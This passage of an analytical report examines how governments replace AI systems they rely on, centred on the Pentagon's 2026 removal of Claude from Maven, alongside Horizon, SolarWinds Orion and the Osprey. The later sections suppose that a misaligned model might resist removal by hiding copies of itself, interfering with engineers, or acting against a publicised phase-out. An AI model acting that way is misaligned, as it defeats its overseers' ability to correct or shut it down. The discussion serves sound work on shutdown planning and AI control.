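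A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0 percent after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in the Polish doctors may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors' skill may have fallen and recovered, or it may never have fallen. The trial cannot settle this because the doctors were not tested without AI during the period of AI use.

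Pilots have worked with automation for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the controls, even though only two of them said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognizing a failed instrument. When they flew an arrival by hand along a route programmed into the computer, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the computer, they missed 5 of 32, by an average of 4,686 feet.

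*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a study in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who fly fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. A retired expert on call may therefore be a weaker fallback than a less experienced colleague who did the work last month.

Imagery analysts who search drone video for vehicles do similar work to the endoscopists, so the Polish result may apply to them. Planners and officials are more like pilots working out where they are and what comes next, the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. Unlike a pilot on approach, though, a staff can divide up work, check records and take more time. The doctors and pilots in these studies had all learned the work before automation took it over, but a new officer may never learn it.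 A headquarters can therefore lose a skill as officers change posts, even if none of them forgets it.

No published study seems to have measured how well staff officers or officials work after losing an AI system they were used to. If a fallback staff that once covered 70 percent of the work lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, it would cover about 55 percent, and the loss from a six-month gap would rise from 74 units to about 101. Regular practice could limit the decline in skill.

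### Plans that assume the output

The air campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026 shows how much work an armed force may come to expect from such a system. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

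Some of the first day's output came from work done before the attack. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude had produced hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates and priorities, while planners were still preparing for a possible attack. If someone had switched the system off on the first morning, the planners would still have had those lists. The loss would have grown as the lists ran out and the staff had to find new targets and check what the strikes had hit.

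Once commanders count on hundreds of targets a day, they can plan flights, munitions and repairs around that number. Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon wants to connect its supply-chain data to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. No public plan shows whether those preparations assume the pace of targeting that Maven allows, but if they do, a shutdown would disrupt supply as well as targeting.

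Larger plans raise v. They also lower q, even if the fallback doesn't get worse. Staff who can do 0.2 units of work a day cover 20 percent of the work of a system that adds one unit a day, but only 13 percent if it adds 1.5. In the six-month example, this change raises the losses from a shutdown from 164 units to 254.

Armies bombed many targets before Maven existed, but without AI they may not have been able to match the speed and scale of these strikes. Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that it would have been impossible, or almost impossible, to carry out the strikes "in that way" without AI. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies that the old methods could manage about 100. Kane and Chaudhry's comparison with 2003 implies a figure nearer 500, though the staff was much larger then.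 On these figures, q, the share of the work the staff could have done without Maven, is between 0.1 and just under 0.5, and the loss from a six-month gap is between about 110 and 182 units. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, so without Maven much of the staff's time would go back to gathering.

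Switching off only the language model would probably have hurt the campaign less than switching off all of Maven. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If the old limit was about 100 targets a day, Maven without a language model could have handled about 1,000, roughly what the campaign's first day required and well above its later pace. The campaign therefore seems to have depended much more on Maven than on Claude, though the figures are too rough to settle the matter. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting and summarizing intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting. But one of the Post's sources said the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the system.

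It is unclear how much of the work Claude did. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) describes a sworn statement from June in which Stanley credited Grok with the efficiency that let Maven's users strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the Axios report that Grok was still limited to unclassified networks two weeks before the war. Stanley was also arguing against a lawsuit that sought to shut down the turbines powering Grok's data center, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. If Grok did share the work, the military depended less on Claude than other reports suggest.

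The Pentagon does not seem to have published any comparison of staffs planning the same campaign with and without Maven. According to Newsmax, it declined to comment on the system's performance in the war. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon also declined to give the publication specific examples of what the system had produced. The Pentagon disclosed that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next, but usage figures are a poor measure of dependence.

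### How much use is still shallow

Most government use of AI is probably much easier to stop than Maven. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent in September that the department should not oversell its progress. He said he could do in 20 minutes at home, with his own Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API access, he said, so other software could not call the models directly, and he could not build agents or use the models inside his inbox. When a person has to copy text in and out of a chat window, a shutdown removes a tool but doesn't break a chain of automated steps, so both T and c are small.

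He may have been describing his own access more than the whole portal. In July, the Navy photographed a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, and the Pentagon counted more than 100,000 custom agents. But an agent made in a training session may not do any work that people would miss.

Broader figures also suggest that use is shallow. In June, about 43 percent of the defense workforce used commercial AI tools, according to Rogelberg. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the AI uses the federal government reported over three years, and 11 small agencies accounted for 2 percent of those reported in 2025. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

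So a government could probably switch off most of its chat tools tomorrow with little harm. This is less true of the few functions that depend heavily on AI, such as a targeting cell, which is no easier to run by hand just because a million other people use AI lightly. Light use can also deepen quickly. Another official told Vincent that he turns away any product that his team has not run through AI at least once. His team may form the habit before it needs AI, but if it follows the rule for long enough, it may stop practicing how to work without it. The first official's comparison shows how fast v could rise once the Pentagon gives him the tools he has at home, since a shutdown would then turn his 20-minute task back into four hours of work.

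### Losses that fade and losses that last

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change hurts a country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after it has adjusted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may suffer equally when the price first jumps, but the one that can switch to its own oil at moderate cost is less vulnerable.

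Suppose two offices each lose 0.8 units of work on the first day of a shutdown. In the first office, people relearn the old method, and the daily loss falls steadily to zero over 30 days, for a total of 12 units. The second has retired its old software and has nobody left who knows the work, so it loses 0.8 units a day until a replacement arrives after 180 days, for a total of 144. The shutdown formula holds q fixed throughout the gap, so it gives 144 for both and greatly overstates the first office's loss.

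Prompts are mostly a matter of sensitivity, since people can rewrite them. The Norwegian doctors' experience suggests that rusty skills may be too, although no one has shown how quickly staff officers recover theirs. Missing accreditation can remain a problem until a rival system is approved. Retired systems, eliminated posts and officers who never learned the work make an institution vulnerable, because it can't fix these problems in the first month, however hard it tries.

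Plans are harder to classify. A commander who loses Maven can plan for 300 targets a day instead of 1,000, and the lasting loss then depends on how much the other 700 targets mattered.

Complaints in the first days of a shutdown mostly reflect sensitivity. In March 2026, a Pentagon official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. This shows that the work had slowed down, but not whether it would stay slow. A ministry would learn about as much by switching a system off for a day. It would have to leave the system off for weeks to find out how vulnerable the ministry is.

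## What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude?

In February 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems, but it kept using the model while other companies' models took over the work. The Pentagon says it finished the removal in October, a little over seven months later. It never switched Claude off for a few weeks to test how well it could manage without it. Most of the dispute was about the vendor's terms, and nobody accused the model of pursuing its own aims.

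### Two limits on use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what went wrong. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process and held a top secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

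The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. According to Lin, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

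In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not foresee. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses he feared, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

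Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, and no American company had received it before.

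The threat to commandeer Claude gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that the Pentagon would drop the company, because a government that would force a company to keep supplying a product presumably needs it. Amodei refused in public on February 26. The government dropped Anthropic anyway, but made this much easier for itself by excluding the vendor immediately and the model later.

### An order with a six-month exception

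At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He also forbade every company that works with the military to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran while Claude was still in use.

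Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration took Anthropic's models off the AI service it runs for other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access by March 3, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so at least one department ordered Claude disabled before it knew what depended on it.

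Contractors bore some of the disruption. Their trade associations told Lin's court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and of companies that had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Some could not tell which rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude. But the agencies could mostly do without Claude, or thought they could, and they dropped it within about a week. The six-month exception for the military suggests the White House expected that suddenly ending its use there would do real damage.

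On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then told military leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. The court's record dates her memo March 5, while CBS News, which obtained a copy, dates it March 6. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

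Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. There seems to be no public record of how many she granted.

This rule made sense for a dispute with a vendor because it kept the dispute from halting work that nothing else could do. It would be a poor rule for a model that might be dangerous. A shutdown is most disruptive to activities that have no alternative, but a misaligned model could probably also do the most harm there. Overseers who consider only whether an alternative exists will leave the model running in those activities even when the possible harm is much greater than the loss from stopping it.

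### Bringing in the replacements

In early March, no rival model was running on the Pentagon's classified systems yet, so the Pentagon had to get others approved and connected to replace Claude. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and contracts with Google and Elon Musk's xAI followed. The number of authorized vendors grew from one to eight in May.

Authorization alone did not move any work. A former senior defense official told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools. By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was more positive, telling Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified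 excluding it, so his praise for its rivals is weak evidence. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he said would have been a mistake even without the dispute because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

At the same meeting, on September 10, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the work had moved and promised that the rest would move by the end of the month. It is not clear what the percentage measured. Ninety percent of users could have moved while the systems hardest to change still ran on Claude.

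Two deadlines had already passed by then. Hegseth's six months ended on August 27, and Davies's 180 days ended on September 1 or 2, depending on the date of her memo. The Pentagon also seems to have missed Michael's September 30 deadline by a few days. On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original deadline. The BBC could not establish why the work had taken longer than planned.

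Even so, the Pentagon took less time than the 12 to 18 months Joe Saunders had estimated. His estimate was for a formal process that the Pentagon apparently shortened, or had already begun for some of the rival models. It may still prove right for individual weapons or communications systems whose status is secret.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael had said that Maven moved months before September, but several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before October 5. They said it was used for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran. They regarded it as a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. They also described Claude's work inside Maven, such as helping officials write one-page briefs for their superiors.

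Both accounts could be accurate. The BBC's sources said Claude was used in operations in the last days of September, but it is less clear whether they meant inside Maven. Claude may have been removed from Maven by early summer but kept in other analysis tools, which would then have been part of Michael's last 10 percent. Or Palantir may have made another model the default in Maven but left Claude available to some users. Some of the BBC's sources may instead have had outdated information, since they included former officials and contractors. Michael was in a better position to know, but he had more reason to say that the job was nearly done.

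Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the slow removal showed that such models are "not just plug and play". She attributed the slowness to how deeply Claude was embedded in Maven. If Michael is right about Maven, though, the Pentagon moved its best-known use of Claude early and spent the last months on less visible ones. In that case, a ministry would be unwise to use its best-known system to estimate how long a removal will take.

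The October statement may also have been too broad. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, adding that it also did not use Claude for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses.

Cyber defense is a likely exception. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it, only weeks after Hegseth's designation. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". But Stan (2026), in *Emil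 Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had therefore probably removed Claude from its war operations by early October, but it may not have removed every Anthropic model from every office.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The California case challenged the designation under a 2010 law on military technology purchases, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

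Neither case stopped the removal. On March 26 Lin suspended the orders before her but left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers. On April 8 Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war may have slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude, but it also made these judges less willing to interfere.

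In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this to mean covert acts, not a supplier's openly stated contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would work, and she found no sign that he had considered any. Ordinary procurement rules would have let him remove Claude with Anthropic's help.

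Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses said that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone installs it. The government offered no evidence to contradict them and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

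On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He reasoned that Anthropic could build its contract limits into a model through training, so a defense system that relied on Claude might not work when soldiers needed it. Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed one overseas operation.

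Lin had examined what seem to be the same two episodes and considered them minor. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

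The judges also disagreed about whether a supplier's motives matter. The 2018 act covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

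The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This part of the reasoning has some force, because neither inspection nor testing can establish for certain what a model will do, so a customer has to rely partly on whoever trained it. But the same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so a government that removed Claude for this reason alone would have to remove its replacements too.

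In practice, the government needed to win only one of the cases. Contractors who use Anthropic's models in Pentagon work still face legal risk despite Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court had not yet decided. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, because the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, as Lin herself wrote.

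### Did the Pentagon need Claude, or not fear it?

The Pentagon took Claude out of wartime use even though some of the people who worked with it considered it critical. If Palantir's Shyam Sankar is right that the change had no operational impact, the Pentagon lost little by removing it. The case is evidence against the view that an armed force can never give up an AI system once it has used it in war.

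But the Pentagon also relied for seven months on a system it called an unacceptable risk. Davies wrote of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" in a memo that allowed the military to keep using Claude for another 180 days, and the Pentagon missed that deadline too.

Officials may have believed the warnings but felt unable to stop using Claude, which would be a clear example of dependence overriding a safety concern. Or they may not have believed the warnings. On March 4, one day after the designation and two days after his own memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with this message, the threat to use the Defense Production Act, or the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The D.C. Circuit's majority did accept that the Pentagon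 had reasonable grounds for concern, but that doesn't mean the concern was urgent.

The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon needed Claude for a while and did not much fear it. The six-month exception, the exemptions and the late finish suggest that it needed the model, and Michael's email and the use of Mythos suggest that it was not very afraid. If so, the case is better evidence of how long it takes to replace a model than of how a government would treat one it believed to be dangerous.

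A phased removal is attractive because the institution avoids most of the gap. In the earlier example with a weak fallback, the Pentagon would lose 0.8 units for each day without the system and 20 units from switching. Over 220 days, it would lose 196 units with an immediate shutdown but only 20 with a phased removal. The phased removal avoids 176 units of loss but keeps the suspect system running for another 220 days. If the possible harm is 1,000 units, the phased removal is better as long as the chance of that harm during those days is below 17.6 percent. An official who sincerely thought the risk was higher should have stopped at once. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a government can call a risk unacceptable, keep the system for months and still act sensibly if it thinks the risk is fairly small.

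### Why a dangerous model would be harder to remove

The Pentagon complained that Claude might do too little. It wanted a model without Anthropic's two limits, which it worried would get in the way of a mission. Overseers of a misaligned model would instead worry that it might do things nobody had asked for. Michael's memo did mention hidden biases and backdoors, but as things a hostile Anthropic might put into Claude. The Pentagon audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

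Because the Pentagon's dispute was with one company, it could switch to rival models of roughly similar ability. After the switch, it depended on language models about as much as before. If officials had come to distrust all such models, they would have had to return the work to people and older software. Some staff did this briefly in March, when they went back to searching data in Excel, but the Pentagon as a whole never tried it.

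Anthropic also did not resist the removal. It fought the designation in court but had offered all along to help with the move. No one has reported that Claude resisted by hiding copies of itself or interfering with the engineers who replaced it. Another vendor might refuse to cooperate, and a more capable model with aims of its own might resist being replaced.

If the model were misaligned, a public six-month phase-out could itself be dangerous. Claude's job was to sift and summarize reports, and Hegseth's order was widely reported. A misaligned model in Claude's position could have learned of its removal from those documents, and would then have had 220 days to act against it while it still had access to military intelligence.

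## When have states switched off other systems they relied on?

The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, and it had other language models to replace it with. Governments have also had to decide whether to stop older kinds of systems that turned out to be dangerous, and some acted much faster. In December 2020, US civilian agencies had until noon the next day to disconnect a network program that Russian spies had infiltrated. Three years later, the US military grounded all its V-22 Osprey aircraft for three months. But Britain's Post Office still runs accounting software that a court found faulty in 2019. These cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they can't show how often governments stop dangerous systems, but they can suggest what makes stopping easier.

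### Horizon

The state-owned Post Office signed its contract for Horizon with Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, in July 1999. Horizon records branches' sales and keeps their accounts. It sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015. A public inquiry linked the software to 13 suicides. In 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that it had caused the shortfalls (The London Economic, *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*).

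The Post Office kept Horizon because its branches could not trade without it. Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's technology chief, says in Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step* that Horizon has more than 80 components and that Fujitsu manages only half of them. They include the till software in the branches and the modules that let a sub-postmaster sell each product, which link to the Post Office's main finance system. The government blames past under-investment, which it says "can't be rectified overnight".

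Keeping the software was also less reckless than it sounds, because the worst harm came from prosecuting people over its faulty accounts. The Post Office could stop taking people to court over Horizon's figures and still use the system to run its tills. According to LBC, the faults were in earlier versions of the software, though the Post Office still wants to get rid of it.

The Post Office's attempts to replace Horizon have gone badly. It tried to build its own successor, the New Branch IT system, which was due in March 2024 at a cost of £200 million. According to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*, the likely cost rose to as much as £2 billion, and staff heard that the government had refused to pay running costs of £1 million a week. The Post Office gave up on the project and looked for outside suppliers instead. TechRadar's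 *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts the value of that procurement at £492 million.

Each delay in replacing Horizon led to another deal with Fujitsu. The Post Office had to keep Horizon's old data centers and pay to strengthen them. The Stack questioned what £36 million would buy in data centers that the Post Office hoped to leave in 16 months. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* then kept Fujitsu on until March 2026. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Post Office confirmed that a further extension runs to March 2027 and costs £41 million before tax. It warned in its official notice of that extension that it might need another six to 12 months.

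In May 2026 the Post Office named two companies, Accenture and One View Commerce, to take over Horizon and build its replacement. By the end of June it had put off signing the contract for the new till system three times, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). Anastassi has promised that Fujitsu will be gone by summer 2027 and Horizon by 2030, probably earlier. If Horizon lasts until 2030, it will have run for 11 years after the High Court's ruling. The Post Office is replacing the vendor first and the software later. This helps if the main worry is Fujitsu, but it does not fix any faults that remain in the code.

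### SolarWinds Orion

US federal agencies used Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor traffic and manage devices on their networks. Administrators commonly gave Orion what *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* calls "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor everything. That paper is from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the networks of US civilian agencies.

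In early 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor, a means of secret access, in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened next. SolarWinds sent out the updates without noticing the backdoor. On each customer's network the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection, then began collecting information. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the file and that the spies broke into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The spies had been inside some networks for months before a security firm found evidence of the campaign in November.

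On Sunday, December 13, CISA ordered agencies in emergency directive *ED 21-01* to disconnect or power down the affected versions of SolarWinds Orion immediately. Their chief information officers had to attest by noon on Monday that they had done so. CISA knew of no other way to limit the danger, and it barred agencies from reinstalling Orion, even with a patch from SolarWinds, until it gave them permission. Before switching off the servers, agencies with the right skills had to copy the machines' memory to preserve evidence for investigators.

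Five days after the order, CISA narrowed it to the versions of Orion that contained the backdoor. On January 6, 24 days after the order, CISA set out how agencies could use Orion again. The National Security Agency had verified that a new version was free of the malicious code. Agencies that found no sign of further intrusion could rebuild their Orion servers with that version. They had to formally accept the remaining risk, block Orion from the public internet and install every later update within 48 hours. Agencies where the spies had gone further had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA. CISA warned all agencies that the spies had studied Orion's code and might well find other flaws in it.

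A CISA official told GAO that the majority of agencies with affected versions completed the required steps. That relies on the agencies' own reports, and six of the 23 large civilian agencies said they lacked the data to work out what had happened on their networks. The agencies certainly lost some of their view of their own networks when they disconnected Orion, at a time when they needed to search those networks for spies. There seems to be no public tally of work that stopped or slowed, perhaps because there was little of it or because no one counted.

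Getting rid of the spies took much longer than switching off Orion, and may have caused most of the disruption. Agencies had to assume that every machine Orion had monitored was compromised, rebuild those machines and change the passwords Orion had stored. CISA gave the worst-affected agencies until July 16, 2021, to finish, 215 days after the original order. In August, some still had not finished but planned to. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told agencies to investigate and prepare their networks, then begin the eviction by cutting the whole network off from the internet. CISA warned that the eviction could disrupt critical functions.

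### The Osprey

The V-22 Osprey tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing eight airmen. It was the fourth fatal Osprey crash since 2022, and 12 people had died in the other three. Early findings pointed to a failed part, and on December 6 the military grounded every Osprey in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The Naval Air Systems Command, which decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, lifted the grounding on March 8, 2024, after 93 days (NAVAIR, 2024).

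NAVAIR did not say which aircraft covered the Osprey's missions in the meantime. According to GAO, the services use the Osprey for missions that can require both a helicopter and an airplane. Either could presumably do part of the job, but a mission that required flying as far as an airplane and landing like a helicopter would have been hard to cover. The gap could have been large, since the Marine Corps alone had 348 Ospreys in June 2025.

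NAVAIR let the Osprey fly again after changing the aircraft's maintenance and operating procedures, and each service then followed its own plan for resuming flights. Officials told reporters that they understood better, but still not completely, why the part had failed. PBS reported that Colonel Brian Taylor, the program's manager, said nobody had seen that part fail that way before. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, objected that the Pentagon had lifted the grounding without giving his committee answers about the aircraft's safety.

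GAO found in December 2025 that the services had still not resolved all of the Osprey's safety risks, such as a shortage of maintenance staff, or settled who was responsible for ensuring that known risks were addressed. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the rates of the most serious accidents in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were 36 to 88 percent higher than in the previous eight years. These figures suggest that the Osprey had problems beyond the one failed part. They do not show that it returned to service too early, because those two years include the Yakushima crash and others before the grounding.

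### Why they ended differently

| | Horizon | SolarWinds Orion | V-22 Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Branch sales and accounts | Monitoring and managing networks | Military transport |
| Evidence of danger | Wrongful convictions; High Court ruling in 2019 | Backdoor in software updates | Four fatal crashes; a failed part in the last |
| Time allowed | Contract end dates, which the Post Office kept moving | Until noon the next day | None once the order came, a week after the crash |
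| Time taken | 11 years from the ruling, if Horizon lasts until 2030 | About a day to disconnect; seven months or more to remove the spies | Grounded for 93 days |
| Fallback | None ready | Probably other network tools | Helicopters and airplanes, for part of the work |
| Result | Still running in 2026 | Allowed back after 24 days, with conditions | Flying again, with some risks unresolved |

Stronger evidence did not lead to faster action. The Post Office kept using Horizon after a court had examined its faults in detail, while CISA acted before anyone knew which agencies the spies had entered.

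The availability of a substitute explains more. In the threshold formula, the Post Office had a fallback share close to zero and a replacement time of many years, so only an enormous expected harm would have justified switching Horizon off. An agency without Orion could still answer its mail and pay benefits, even if its technicians saw less of what was happening on the network. CISA's next emergency directive, in March 2021, dealt with flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs email, and let agencies patch their servers instead of disconnecting them. The simpler explanation for the difference is that Microsoft had a patch ready and SolarWinds did not, though it may be that email is harder to do without.

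It also matters how easily people can see the harm. Eight deaths in one crash are obvious, and a technician can check a server for a known malicious file. Horizon's errors, however, looked like theft by the sub-postmasters who reported them. The Post Office treated the accounts as evidence against them when it should have checked the accounts. This helps explain why the scandal lasted so long before the 2019 ruling, but not why Horizon was still running seven years later.

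The same is true of who was harmed. At first Horizon's errors mostly hurt sub-postmasters, who had no power to switch it off, whereas the Osprey's failures killed the services' own people and Orion's backdoor exposed the agencies' own secrets. Since then victims of the Horizon scandal have received about £1.5 billion in compensation, so they no longer bear the losses alone. The Post Office still lacked a replacement, and it has kept extending the contract even though the harm had become public and expensive.

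The disruption a shutdown causes, and who bears it, also matters. CISA ordered other agencies to stop using a tool, and those agencies had to manage without it, whereas the Post Office would have had to close its own counters.

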